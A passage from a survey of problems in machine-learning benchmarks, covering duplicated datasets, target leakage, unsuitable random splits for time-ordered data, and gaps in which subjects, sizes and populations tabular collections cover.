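Of the 491 duplicates that TabArena's curators removed, 254 were alternative versions of other datasets. These included the 118 Feynman and 62 Friedman datasets from the previous section. Most came from PMLB, and if all 180 did, they would make up 40% of the 450 PMLB datasets that the curators examined.

The 62 Friedman datasets are nearly the same dataset in different sizes. They all use the same kind of formula, which statisticians use to test regression methods, with different numbers of rows and features. The Feynman datasets vary more because each represents a different equation, and they are useful for testing whether a method can recover a formula from data. But an average over all of PMLB gives a lot of weight to methods that suit smooth formulas, and success on those formulas may have little bearing on predicting whether a borrower will repay.

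Disguised names make copies harder to spot. Several datasets in the earlier benchmarks came from the AutoML Challenges, competitions for AutoML software. The organisers often gave the datasets meaningless names, presumably to stop contestants from looking them up. Erickson and colleagues found that most of these datasets were altered versions of others, and that some benchmark creators had included both versions without realising it.

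TALENT contains duplicated datasets, even though Ye and colleagues excluded complete duplicates. "Company bankruptcy" and "taiwanese bankruptcy" both have 6,819 rows and 95 features and are almost certainly the same data. Wine quality appears at least five times. There are regression and classification versions for red wine (1,599 rows) and for white (4,898), and another regression dataset has 6,497 rows, the sum of the two.

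TALENT seems to contain NASA's PC3 dataset three times, once uncleaned and once after each of two rounds of cleaning. Besides pc3, with 1,563 rows, it has "PieChart3", with 1,077, and "PizzaCutter3", with 1,043, both of which have the initials PC. The most heavily cleaned version of PC3 that Petrić and colleagues examined had 1,077 rows, and their own rules removed another 34, leaving 1,043. Comparing exact file hashes or dataset names would not have revealed the duplication.

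Such copies also make it harder to check for overlap with pretraining data, which a later section covers. Ye and colleagues report that TabPFN's developers used only two TALENT datasets, PieChart3 and PizzaCutter3, to select their model. If both are versions of PC3, pc3 itself should also count as an overlap.

### The effective number of datasets

Families of related datasets make a suite less informative than its length suggests. A short calculation shows by how much. Let each result be the difference between the scores of methods A and B on one dataset. Suppose there are n results, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n−1)rσ², so the variance of their mean is

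σ² × (1 + (n−1)r) / n.

If m results were unrelated, their mean would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of datasets:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

With no correlation, the effective number of datasets m equals the actual number n, and with perfect correlation it is 1. At a correlation of 0.9, six datasets count as 1.09 and 62 count as 1.11. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so adding more datasets to a family soon makes almost no difference.

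CC18's 72 tasks include two families of six, one from the NASA data and one from the "mfeat" data, which describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits by six different sets of features. If the correlation is 0.9 within each family and zero elsewhere, the 60 other tasks contribute 60σ² to the variance of the sum, and each family contributes 6σ² + 30 × 0.9σ², or 33σ². The total is 126σ², so the effective number of tasks is 72²/126, or about 41.

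Keeping one task from each family would remove ten tasks and leave 62 unrelated ones. This would make the average more precise, because the full suite counts each family six times even though its six tasks provide little more information than one. Averaging within each family first, and then counting the family once, works about as well and keeps all the data.

This affects tests of whether one method is better than another. By Demšar's formula from the first section, comparing four methods requires a gap in average rank of 0.55 with 72 datasets and 0.73 with 41. The formula was not designed for an effective number of datasets, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a gap of 0.6 on CC18 is weaker evidence than it appears.

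The result is sensitive to the assumed correlation of 0.9. The effective number is 51 at a correlation of 0.5 and 58 at 0.3. The true correlation probably differs between families, and it depends on which two methods are compared. Two neural networks may differ similarly on all six digit datasets, while a tree model may do well with some of the feature sets and badly with others.

### Why removing duplicates may not change the ranking

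Ye and colleagues kept related datasets in TALENT unless they overlapped completely. They argue that different versions reflect real differences in how people collect and prepare data, and that the best method on one version is not always among the best on another. They report that removing repeated versions does not significantly affect the methods' average ranks when a benchmark has many datasets.

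This is compatible with the calculation above, because an average can stay almost the same while being less certain than it looks. TALENT includes nine exchange-rate datasets, on which Ye and colleagues say tree-based methods generally do badly. Suppose a tree method has an average rank of 20 on those nine and 8 on the other 291. Its overall average is 8.36, and removing the nine improves it only to 8. In a suite of 51 datasets with the same nine, the average would be 10.1, and removing them would improve it by more than two places. The ranking could also stay the same in a small suite if the same methods did well on both the exchange-rate datasets and the others.

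Related datasets also make the average less certain than the number of datasets implies. If the nine exchange-rate datasets, the six mfeat datasets and the seven apparent NASA datasets in TALENT had a correlation of 0.9 within each family, those 22 datasets alone would reduce the effective number from 300 to about 210 and make the average about 20% less certain. With so many datasets, this rarely matters when the gap between methods is large, but it could when methods are nearly level.

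Ye and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about TALENT's overall ranking but is weak evidence about smaller suites. Because it concerns repeated datasets, it also can't show whether repeated rows within each dataset inflate the scores. It doesn't apply when someone tunes a method on one version of a dataset and tests it on another, because the overlap itself then causes the harm.

### Copies in image collections

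Image benchmarks have long contained duplicates too. Researchers have for years compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Vangala and colleagues cite Barz and Denzler, who found that 3.3% of the test images in one of these collections had duplicates in the training set.

Medical imaging now has the problem on a larger scale, because researchers combine many small public datasets to train large models. Kirchhoff and colleagues examined 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Their standard hash found fewer than half of these. They found the other 62,436 by adapting the method to particular datasets and tracing sources by hand. The number of pairs overstates the redundancy, since four copies of one scan make six pairs. The surplus copies amount to 40,635 scans, or 7.2% of the collection.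 These figures are minimums because the methods miss some copies.

Kirchhoff and colleagues found that 136 of 253 datasets overlapped with at least one other, counting the 782 datasets from the OpenNeuro archive as one. Some scans appear in several collections. For example, the liver scans in LiTS are also in CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those collections. A researcher who trains on one of these datasets and tests on another may not realize that many of the test scans were also in the training data.

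Vangala and colleagues measured how such copies affect scores on three popular sets of brain-tumour images on Kaggle. In the most widely used, the Nickparvar set, 460 of 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-copy in the training set. In another, the SARTAJ set, 22.3% of the test images were exact copies of training images, and 82.9% of the whole set was also in the Nickparvar set. A study that trained on Nickparvar and used SARTAJ as an external test set would therefore be testing mostly on images from the same collection.

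They trained nine neural networks on the Nickparvar training images, three times each, and tested them with and without the 460 copied images. Removing the copies raised balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, by 0.009 on average. The best network scored 0.950 with and without the copies, and the weakest improved from 0.589 to 0.622. The ranking of the nine networks stayed the same.

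Vangala and colleagues suggest several explanations. The copied images may be harder than the others, or the networks may not have trained for long enough to memorize individual images. The task may also be so easy that memorizing adds nothing. To check the first explanation, they tested two existing models that had not been trained on these data. One performed better on the copied images than on the others and the other performed worse, so the test did not settle whether the copied images were harder.

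Removing the copies left other faults in the benchmark. Among the 201 test images that could be traced to an original patient, 95.5% had another image of the same patient in the training set. The images without tumours also came from a different source from most of the others, and their files differed as a result. A boosted-tree model given only details such as file size and image dimensions could tell tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network, given the images themselves, reached 0.989. A network could therefore score well partly by recognising where an image came from.

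The networks' ranking did change when Vangala and colleagues tested them on the SARTAJ images that were not in the Nickparvar set. The best network on the original test fell to seventh, while ResNet-18, an older design, rose from eighth to third. Some of this change may be due to chance or to known labelling errors in SARTAJ.

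## Leakage and unsuitable train-test splits

A row that appears in both the training and test sets can give a model the answer to a test example. Leakage can also come from a column, a preprocessing step or the split itself.

### How answers reach the model

The simplest leak is a column that contains the target or part of it. In the New York taxi data, for example, one feature is the total the passenger paid, which includes the tip that models have to predict. Another dataset, SGEMM, has four measurements of how long a graphics processor takes to multiply two matrices. The version in a popular suite uses one measurement as the target and keeps the other three as features, so a model can predict the target almost entirely from those three.

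Preprocessing all the rows before splitting them can leak the target. Suppose the bank replaces each borrower's town with the share of borrowers there who repaid. If borrower 7 is the only one from her town, the new column contains 0, which is her own label. The bank should calculate the shares from the training rows alone. Some steps leak much less. Filling a gap in the income column with the mean gives 39.8 if the bank uses all ten borrowers and 42.2 if it uses the six training borrowers, and neither number reveals who repaid. Uploaders often process data before anyone has chosen a split, and downloaders can't undo this without the raw data. Erickson and colleagues therefore excluded datasets from TabArena if preprocessing all the rows had leaked the target.

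Leakage also occurs when rows from the same person or object are in both the training and test sets. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for recognising the phases of hand gestures, which comes from seven videos of three people. Papers usually split its rows at random, so nearly every test row comes from a video that is also in the training set. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on a new person, or even on a new video of the same person.

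With data collected over time, a random split lets a model train on data recorded later than the test data. In one dataset, the task is to predict the number of rental bikes in use at a given hour. If the test hour is 3 p.m., the training rows may well include 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on the same day, but a company predicting demand would not yet know the 4 p.m. figure.

Removing a column that leaks the target fixes that leak, as long as useful features remain. Leaks between related rows require a different split, which is possible only if the dataset still has a column identifying the person or time each row came from.

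### Patients and hospitals

Related rows can be hard to separate in medical image datasets. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced patients through collections of microscope slides used to train and test models that answer questions about tissue. Most of these collections draw on the same public archive of cancer cases. In one collection, WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the test patients also appear in the training set.

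To see whether this matters, they took a model trained on WSI-Bench and tested it on another benchmark that includes both familiar and new patients. On diagnosis questions, it was right 64.8% of the time for familiar patients and 61.4% for new ones. On questions about microscopic detail, the figures were 71.8% and 64.3%. The model scored higher on familiar patients in all four comparisons, but this is weak evidence of the size of the effect. The comparison on microscopic detail has only 14 questions about new patients, so a single answer changes the score by seven points, and some of the comparisons share patients. An earlier study they cite, by Bussola and colleagues, found that scores were inflated by up to 41 points when small pieces of one patient's slides were in both the training and test sets.

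Separating the patients may not be enough. Another collection, WSI-VQA, has no patient in both its training and test sets, but every hospital that supplied test slides also supplied training slides. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could reliably recognise a slide's source, with a ROC AUC of at least 0.955. A split by patient is fair for a model that will serve the same hospitals, but testing a model meant for new hospitals requires holding out entire hospitals.

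### The electricity dataset

The best-studied time-ordered dataset covers the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. According to OpenML, it has 45,312 rows, one for each half-hour from May 1996 to December 1998. The target is whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The features include the date, time of day, price and demand.

The target tends to stay the same for long stretches. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, report that 58% of the labels are "down". After a "down", the next label is "down" again 87% of the time, and after an "up" it is "up" again 83% of the time. A rule that always repeats the last label is therefore right with probability

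0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.85.

If the labels were independent, it would be right only 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, of the time.

In ten-fold cross-validation with random splits, about 81% of test periods have both neighbouring half-hours in the training folds, so a model can interpolate between them. If each label depends only on the one before it, a period between two equal labels has the same label about 97% of the time. The two neighbours differ about a quarter of the time, and then they barely help to predict the label. Neighbouring labels alone would therefore give an accuracy of about 86%, hardly better than repeating the last label.

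However, Rubachev and colleagues report that models that look up similar training rows can come close to 100% on a random split. The price column probably explains the rest. The 24-hour average changes slowly, so on any one day roughly one price separates "up" from "down". For example, if the training rows for a day include "down" at prices of 50 and 55 and "up" at 60 and 64, a test row from that day with a price of 62 is almost certainly "up". About 43 of each day's 48 periods are outside the test fold, which is enough to find the cut-off. This would also explain why neural networks caught up with trees on this dataset once researchers treated dates as categories, since a separate category for each day makes it easier to learn a separate cut-off.

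None of this helps with forecasting, because future labelled rows don't exist yet. It would help someone fill gaps in an old record, and Tschalzev and colleagues defend the random split for that use.

### Repeating the last label

Researchers who study data streams usually keep the electricity rows in order. Their methods predict each row's label, then are updated with the correct label before predicting the next. This avoids training on future rows, but for years many studies lacked an adequate baseline. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that repeating the last label scores 85.3%, whereas always predicting "down" scores about 58%.

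Bifet and colleagues collected the published accuracies of 16 methods on this dataset, only six of which exceeded 85.3%. The highest, 89.6%, came from a test on only part of the data. Žliobaitė also ran 11 learning methods with the same software, and only two of them beat the rule. The method with the published accuracy of 89.6% scored 82.7% in that comparison.

Many of these methods were supposed to detect when the market had changed and adapt to it. Žliobaitė shows why a high score is poor evidence that they did. A method that ignores the features and predicts the most common label since its last restart scores about 58% if it never restarts, and 85% if it restarts after every row and so just repeats the last label. Restarting at random gives a score in between, so a useless change detector can improve accuracy just by raising many false alarms.

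The ten methods that scored below 85.3% may still have learned something. The rule needs the correct label from half an hour earlier, and when that label is unavailable, a method that predicts from demand and time of day might be useful. But the published comparisons gave no reason to prefer those ten methods in the setting tested.

Bifet and colleagues propose a score that takes the rule into account. If p is a method's accuracy and q is the accuracy of repeating the last label, the score is

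(p − q) / (1 − q).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a method that only matches the accuracy of repeating the last label, and negative for anything worse. On the electricity data, an accuracy of 88.5% becomes 0.22 and 82.8% becomes −0.17. They found the same problem in a well-known dataset of network intrusions, where repeating the last label is right 99% of the time. On a dataset of ozone levels, however, repeating the last label is right 94% of the time and always predicting the larger class is right 97% of the time, so both baselines are necessary.

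MOA, a common software package for data streams, now includes the rule and the new score (*temporal dependency in classification*). The dataset also remains in use. For example, *AIBL* (2026) tests a method on it in time order, using the first 10,000 rows for preparation and the remaining 35,312 for testing.

### TabReD's audit of 100 datasets

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks for tabular neural networks, checking each one's source and how researchers split it. They found leaks in 11. Among the datasets without leaks or other serious faults, they judged that 53 might change over time because they contain data collected over a period. Only 15 of those had timestamps that would allow a split by date.

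| Suite | Datasets with leaks | Sound datasets that need a time-based split | Of these, with timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn et al. | 7 of 44 | 22 | 5 |
| TabZilla | 3 of 36 | 12 | 0 |
| WildTab | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TableShift | 0 of 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Gorishniy et al. (2024) | 1 of 10 | 7 | 1 |

(Some datasets appear in more than one suite, and the audit also covered datasets outside these five, so the first two columns of counts don't add up to 11 and 53.)

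The two suites with the most leaks, TabZilla and the one by Grinsztajn and colleagues, consist of OpenML datasets chosen largely by size and by the scores of simple models. Such filters can't detect that three columns are alternative targets. WildTab and TableShift test models on data that differ from the training data, but they mostly cover sharper changes than the gradual drift that concerned Rubachev and colleagues.

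The 11 leaks are better established than the 53 cases of possible drift. For most of the leaks, the audit identifies a specific column, a repeated object or a split that exposes the answer. The 53 cases rest on a judgement about how the data arose, and most of these datasets lack timestamps, so nobody can check how much they changed. A random split may give nearly the right score on some of them.

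### Random and time-based splits compared

To measure the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-based splits of each of their eight TabReD datasets by sliding a window along the data, with the test rows always later than the training rows. They also made three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. On every split they ran four models 15 times each, with different random starting points. The models were XGBoost, a plain MLP, an MLP with a richer representation of numbers called MLP-PLR, and TabR-S, a neural network that looks up similar training rows before it predicts.

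Scores were generally worse on the time-based splits, and XGBoost's advantage over the MLPs shrank on six of the eight datasets, most clearly against MLP-PLR. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that trees may be better at exploiting leaks between neighbouring times, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

TabR-S also did relatively better on random splits. It beat the plain MLP at predicting restaurant cooking times and insurance sales, and it even beat XGBoost at predicting temperatures. In the main TabReD comparison, which uses a time-based split, the plain MLP was slightly ahead of TabR on the cooking-time and insurance datasets. The gaps were tiny, and a significance test found no significant difference between the two models on the insurance data.

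A model that looks up similar rows can make poor predictions because the most similar row may be out of date. For example, a flat that resembles one on sale today in every listed feature may have sold for much less three years ago. *TabDivER* (2026) describes this problem on six of the TabReD datasets.

Part of the change in rankings may come from how Rubachev and colleagues chose the models' settings. If a company had one year of data and wanted to predict the next January, TabReD's procedure would train on, say, January to September and validate on October to December, so the final model would never learn from the most recent rows. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the later test set but chose the validation rows at random from all the data before it. Those rows are all older than the test rows, so this is not leakage. The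 random split improved results considerably, most of all for models that look up similar rows, and made the rankings more like those on ordinary benchmarks.

They traced the improvement to training rows that were closer in time to the test rows, and to validation rows that represented the test period with less bias. Random validation was less stable, however, so they designed a time-based alternative that performed about as well. Their results suggest that TabReD understated how well some models handle changing data. They don't justify random test splits, which still let a model train on rows that are later than the ones it is tested on.

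Dataset size can confound such comparisons too. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned and combined MLPs still lead on BeyondArena's time-ordered and grouped data. But many of the time-ordered datasets are large, and on time-ordered datasets with up to 100,000 rows, the new foundation model matches the best older methods. Its apparent weakness on time-ordered data may therefore be partly due to dataset size.

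### How many datasets suit a random split

While curating TabArena, Erickson and colleagues examined a larger collection than Rubachev and colleagues and reached a similar conclusion. Of the 119 datasets that met all their other criteria, only 51 suited a random split. They say this supports the view that earlier benchmarks used random splits inappropriately.

These numbers also depend on judgement. Rubachev and colleagues marked German Credit, a dataset of diamond prices and one of Miami house sales as needing a time-based split, but TabArena includes all three with random splits. Both choices are defensible. A dealer setting next year's diamond prices needs a test on later data because prices change over time, but someone valuing an old collection may not.

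Purucker and colleagues illustrate how the right split depends on the intended use with two people who have the same records of financial transactions. One wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up, and the other wants to block new frauds as they happen. A random split suits the first person, because the transactions to check come from the same period as the labelled ones. The second needs a time-based split, because a random one would overstate performance. A random split requires the training and test rows to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution, but the rows don't have to be independent.

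Whether a dataset counts as IID therefore depends on its purpose. The curators judged that the original purpose of 68 of the 119 datasets called for something other than a random split. This count doesn't measure how much the scores on those 68 datasets would change with a better split.

### Target leaks in the Grinsztajn suite

The best evidence of how target leaks affect a comparison comes from the suite by Grinsztajn and colleagues, because Tschalzev and colleagues removed the leaks and reran the models. Rubachev and colleagues had found target leaks in three of the suite's 45 datasets, and Tschalzev and colleagues found them in three more. Four other datasets leak through related or repeated rows, so ten have some kind of leak.

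The table gives the average R² over 15 random splits, before and after the repair. The models and tuning are the same as in the earlier preprocessing experiment.

| Dataset | Source of the leak | LightGBM | XGBoost | MLP | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxi | Total paid, including the tip | 0.570 → 0.202 | 0.534 → 0.204 | 0.508 → 0.219 | 0.550 → 0.226 |
| Sulfur | A second, related target | 0.841 → 0.564 | 0.884 → 0.594 | 0.791 → 0.504 | 0.795 → 0.596 |
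| Soil | Wrong column used as the target | 1.000 → 0.968 | 1.000 → 0.968 | 1.000 → 0.895 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| SGEMM | Three other timings | 1.000 → 0.012 | 1.000 → 0.012 | 0.999 → 0.012 | 1.000 → 0.012 |
| Brazilian houses | Rent, property tax and fire insurance | 0.993 → 0.831 | 0.994 → 0.836 | 0.997 → 0.833 | 0.997 → 0.835 |

The sixth dataset, on hospital charges, is missing because all its features are components of the target, and removing them would leave nothing to predict from. In SGEMM, the features that the suite kept are almost useless without the other timings, and Tschalzev and colleagues advise against using the dataset for prediction.

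On the taxi data, LightGBM fell from first place to last, and both neural networks moved ahead of both tree models. Adding trip length, as described earlier, put the tree models back in front. On the sulfur data, XGBoost lost its clear lead. TabM now led by 0.002, which is far too small to matter when scores vary between splits by about 0.06.

The leak in the soil dataset hid a difference between the models. All four scored almost exactly 1 when predicting the wrong target, but the tree-based models scored much higher than the others when predicting the right one. Tschalzev and colleagues find that lead suspiciously large and think the dataset may have other faults.

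### Whether leakage changes the order

Leakage sometimes inflates every method's score without changing the ranking. When Vangala and colleagues removed copied brain images from a test set, the order of nine neural networks stayed the same. On the sulfur data, the plain MLP was last before and after the repair.

A dataset with leakage can still compare methods fairly only if they exploit the leak about equally well, and often they don't. A model that looks up similar rows, such as TabR, benefits most when the answer is in a neighbouring row. Rubachev and colleagues report large gains for TabR on the electricity data and on a dataset about repeat offending that seems to contain many duplicates. Other leaks may favour tree-based models such as LightGBM. One TabZilla dataset splits drawings of capital letters into line segments, one per row, and includes a column for the size of the whole drawing,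 which is the same in every row from that drawing. LightGBM's log loss on this dataset is 0.169, compared with 0.601 for the MLP (lower is better). The size column may be a large part of the reason, but nobody has a clean version of the dataset to check this.

Repairing the datasets can change how the models rank. The models' results on SGEMM are indistinguishable after the repair, so we leave it out. Over the other four datasets, LightGBM's average rank worsens from 2.0 to 3.0, while XGBoost's improves from 2.6 to 2.0 and TabM's from 2.0 to 1.75. This moves LightGBM from a tie for first place to third. However, four datasets are very few, and some of the differences behind these ranks could be due to chance.

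The effect on the full suite would be much smaller. If results on the other 41 datasets stayed the same, LightGBM's average rank would worsen by only 0.09. That could reverse the order of two closely ranked models, but it wouldn't make a poor model look like the best. The reply is therefore more convincing for the overall ranking on a large suite than for any single dataset. It doesn't justify the scores themselves, since someone who expected to predict taxi tips with an R² of 0.57 would get about 0.2.

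An unsuitable split is harder to dismiss in this way because it can affect many datasets in a suite at once. If it favours the same kind of model on most of them, adding similar datasets won't remove that bias from the average.

### Warning signs

Tschalzev and colleagues recommend investigating any dataset on which all models score close to perfect. This check would have caught the leaks in the soil, SGEMM and Brazilian housing data. It would probably have missed the one in the taxi data, where the best score with the leak was 0.57, and perhaps the one in the sulfur data. A near-perfect score may also occur without a leak, because some problems are easy.

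Another sign of leakage is that a model relies almost entirely on one or a few columns. On SGEMM, a random forest given the three other timings makes no use of the remaining features. The next step is to check whether each important column gets its value before the prediction would be made. Income does, but the number of reminder letters from the bank does not. This check requires meaningful column names and some knowledge of the subject, so it is impossible for the many competition datasets with anonymous columns.

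An unusually large lead for a model that looks up similar rows suggests that related rows are on both sides of the split, but such models can also be better for legitimate reasons. A more direct check is to put all the rows for each person, object or period on one side and see how far the score falls. A large fall means that the random split made the task easier, though part of the fall may come from older or less varied training data. This check requires identifiers or dates that many repository datasets no longer have.

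The simplest check for ordered rows is to compare how often consecutive rows share a label with how often they would by chance. In the electricity data, they share a label 85% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. The check takes a few lines of code and no model, but it works only if the file is still in its original order. If someone has shuffled the rows and removed the dates, the labels will look independent even though the leak is still there.

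## Which subjects, sizes, periods and people the collections cover

Even a sound dataset with a fair split measures performance only on problems of its own kind. A clinic with 200 patients and 20,000 gene measurements for each needs results on similar tables, but most general collections contain very few of them. The collections also have gaps in the periods, subjects and people they cover.

### Rows and columns

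Most tables in the general suites are small. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* reports that TabArena's median dataset has 6,497 rows and 17 features. The table below compares the sizes of three suites. The counts for TabArena and BeyondArena come from *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new tabular foundation model. Those for TabBioMed, a biomedical suite, come from the dataset lists in *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026).

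| Suite | Datasets | Under 10,000 rows | 10,000 to 100,000 rows | Over 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| BeyondArena | 142 | 80 | 35 | 27 |
| TabBioMed | 94 | 72 | 19 | 3 |

TabReD's tables have a median of about 7.2 million rows and 261 features, compared with 3,087 rows and 23 features for TabZilla's. However, Rubachev and colleagues used samples of the largest datasets to limit the computation needed for tuning, and no dataset in their experiments had more than about 605,000 rows. Their results therefore don't show how methods compare when trained on millions of rows.

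TabBioMed has 36 datasets with more than 2,000 features, while TabArena's widest has 1,776. Features outnumber rows in 31 TabBioMed datasets and in none of TabArena's. One TabBioMed dataset has 85 rows, each with 22,283 gene measurements. Chance patterns are easy to find in such tables. If the bank recorded 20,000 coin flips for each of its ten borrowers, about 20 of those columns would match repayment perfectly.

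### Age and original form

The smallest datasets are mostly old. Erickson and colleagues found a publication date after 2010 for only four of the 142 tiny datasets they excluded from TabArena. They think this is partly because people used to collect smaller datasets, and they note that many of the 142 seem to come from textbooks and tutorials. Authors want teaching examples with a clear pattern and few complications, so these datasets are probably a poor sample of the small problems people have in practice. Small studies are still common in medicine, for example. TabBioMed has 28 datasets with fewer than 500 rows, several from studies published since 2015.

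The publication date can make data look newer than they are. TabArena's largest medical dataset, on diabetic patients in 130 US hospitals, appeared on UCI in 2014 but covers 1999 to 2008. Treatment has changed since then, so a model that does well on these records may not suit today's patients, though the dataset can still be useful for comparing methods.

Many older tabular datasets were converted from other kinds of data. At least 16 of the datasets that Erickson and colleagues rejected were originally images of handwritten digits or letters. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a row of 784 brightness values, and the table no longer records which pixels were next to each other. Researchers did this before networks designed for images worked well. Reading digits is still a meaningful task, but nobody would now choose a tabular method for it.

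Rubachev and colleagues judged that 25 of the 100 benchmark datasets they examined were not tabular by nature. Another 13 either had no source they could trace or were synthetic, with no details of how the data were generated. Both problems are most common in suites assembled from OpenML with largely automatic filters. Of the 36 datasets in TabZilla's final suite, 12 are not really tabular and 6 are synthetic or untraceable. None of TableShift's 15 datasets has either problem.

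This matters most for TabZilla because its final suite is meant to contain the hardest datasets. A method that handles flattened images well could score highly on it without being any better at predicting loan repayments.

### Subjects

*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabArena's datasets come from ten fields, the largest of which is business and finance. It gives no count for each field, but about a third of the 51 datasets it lists concern customers, loans or bankruptcies. Most datasets on OpenML as a whole, by contrast, probably concern drug discovery. The mix of subjects in a suite therefore reflects its curators' rules more than the repository it came from.

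*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to sort datasets by subject. Its 3,030 tables were drawn from 8,558 datasets: 5,359 from OpenML, 3,020 from Kaggle and 179 from UCI. A language model read each dataset's description and assigned it to one of eight industries or to "Others". The labels make it easy to find all the energy datasets, for example, but they depend on uploaders' descriptions, which can contain very little information, as earlier sections showed.

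It is hard to compare coverage between suites because they use different lists of fields. For example, Jiang and colleagues put everything medical under "Health and Fitness", whereas TabBioMed divides biomedicine into eight domains. The largest of these are clinical data (22 datasets), genomics (14) and drug discovery (13).

### Why some data are missing

Companies hold most of the data that tabular methods are used on, and they rarely publish it. Rubachev and colleagues point out that the public versions are often simplified. A popular dataset on flight delays, for instance, identifies the airline and the two airports but leaves out most other information an airline would use, such as the aircraft's previous flights and the weather. Industrial tables often have hundreds of columns because engineers keep adding anything that might help.

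Kaggle competitions come closest to such data, yet only 4 of the 100 datasets that Rubachev and colleagues examined came from one. Licensing is one reason, because the usual terms let anyone enter and use the data in the competition but don't let a benchmark redistribute them. Most of the datasets that Erickson and colleagues rejected over licensing were from Kaggle, and they considered many of these otherwise well suited to TabArena.

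Privacy has a similar effect on medical data. TabArena accepts only datasets that a program can download without a user account, which rules out hospital records that researchers may see only after training and signing an agreement. TabBioMed includes an unrestricted set of intensive-care records, but the set is a small extract from a much larger hospital database, with 1,776 patients and 34 features. The download rule is sensible for an automated benchmark, which many researchers could not run otherwise, but it excludes some of the best medical data, however well documented.

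Researchers also reuse the same old datasets because they are convenient. A researcher can load a clean UCI table in one line of code and compare new results with hundreds of published ones, whereas a new dataset takes days to prepare and has no published scores.

### A few datasets in many papers

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied dataset use through Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Between 2015 and 2020, papers within most research areas increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

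*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a later analysis of the same website, found that the most popular 10% of language datasets had been used by as many papers as the other 90% combined. For image datasets, the equivalent share was 5%. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the shares were 22% for language and 21% for images, so some of the concentration probably arises because older datasets have had more time to gain users.

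*DataFinder* (2023) describes a system that recommends datasets to researchers, and its training data show the same pattern. In every field they cover, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving in and around the German city of Karlsruhe.

The pattern persists in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports an average of 2.9 datasets per paper and 5.5 uses per dataset, which works out at roughly one distinct dataset for every two papers. A few datasets dominate, and most of the others appear only a few times.

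None of these studies is mainly about tabular data. Concentrating on a few datasets lets researchers compare results between papers, but it also means that any oddity in a popular dataset, such as the layout of Karlsruhe or the rules of a German bank in 1973, affects a large part of the research.

### Easy and similar datasets

Researchers have long suspected that the popular UCI datasets are too easy. Holte (1993) tested single-feature rules in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. His program makes one rule per feature, predicting the most common class for each value or range of values, and keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training rows. For example, the rule "Debt above 10 means no repayment" is right for eight of the ten borrowers. On most of the 16 datasets he tried, the best single-feature rule was only a few percentage points less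 accurate than a full decision tree.

If one column gives most of the achievable accuracy, a dataset leaves little room for a sophisticated method to improve on it. Still, a few percentage points of accuracy can matter a lot in practice, and modern methods are better than the decision trees of 1993.

In *Instance Spaces for Machine Learning Classification*, Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2018) placed datasets on a two-dimensional map according to statistical properties that affect how hard they are to classify. Datasets close together tend to be difficult for the same methods. The researchers found that the UCI collection was not diverse enough to reveal many of the methods' strengths and weaknesses, and proposed generating artificial datasets to fill the empty areas of the map. Olson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about PMLB in 2017, after grouping its datasets by their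 properties and by how well various methods did on them.

Generated data can help explain why a method fails, but they can't show how often real problems fall in those areas. Part of the map may be empty because such problems are rare or because nobody has published them. TabArena's curators excluded artificial data for a related reason.

OmniTabBench gives a more recent indication of how many public datasets are very easy or very hard to predict. After removing duplicates, Jiang and colleagues ran four models on 3,847 datasets and kept those on which at least one model scored between 0.1 and 0.9, using the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for classification and R² for regression. This removed 817 datasets, or 21%. The total combines the very easy datasets with those that no model could predict, including some where the language model had picked the wrong target. Fixed limits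 also ignore differences between problems, since an F1 score of 0.95 may leave no room for improvement on one dataset and be dangerously low on another, such as one used to test for a serious disease.

### The people in the tables

Many benchmark datasets describe people, sometimes from a single, specific group. The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset has 768 rows, each about a woman from a Native American community in Arizona that calls itself the Akimel O'odham. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) summarises Joanna Radin's research on the dataset's history. Displacement and colonisation had made diabetes very common in the community, which led scientists to study its members intensively. Taking part did not significantly reduce diabetes or obesity among them. Machine-learning researchers have since used the data thousands of times as a toy problem.

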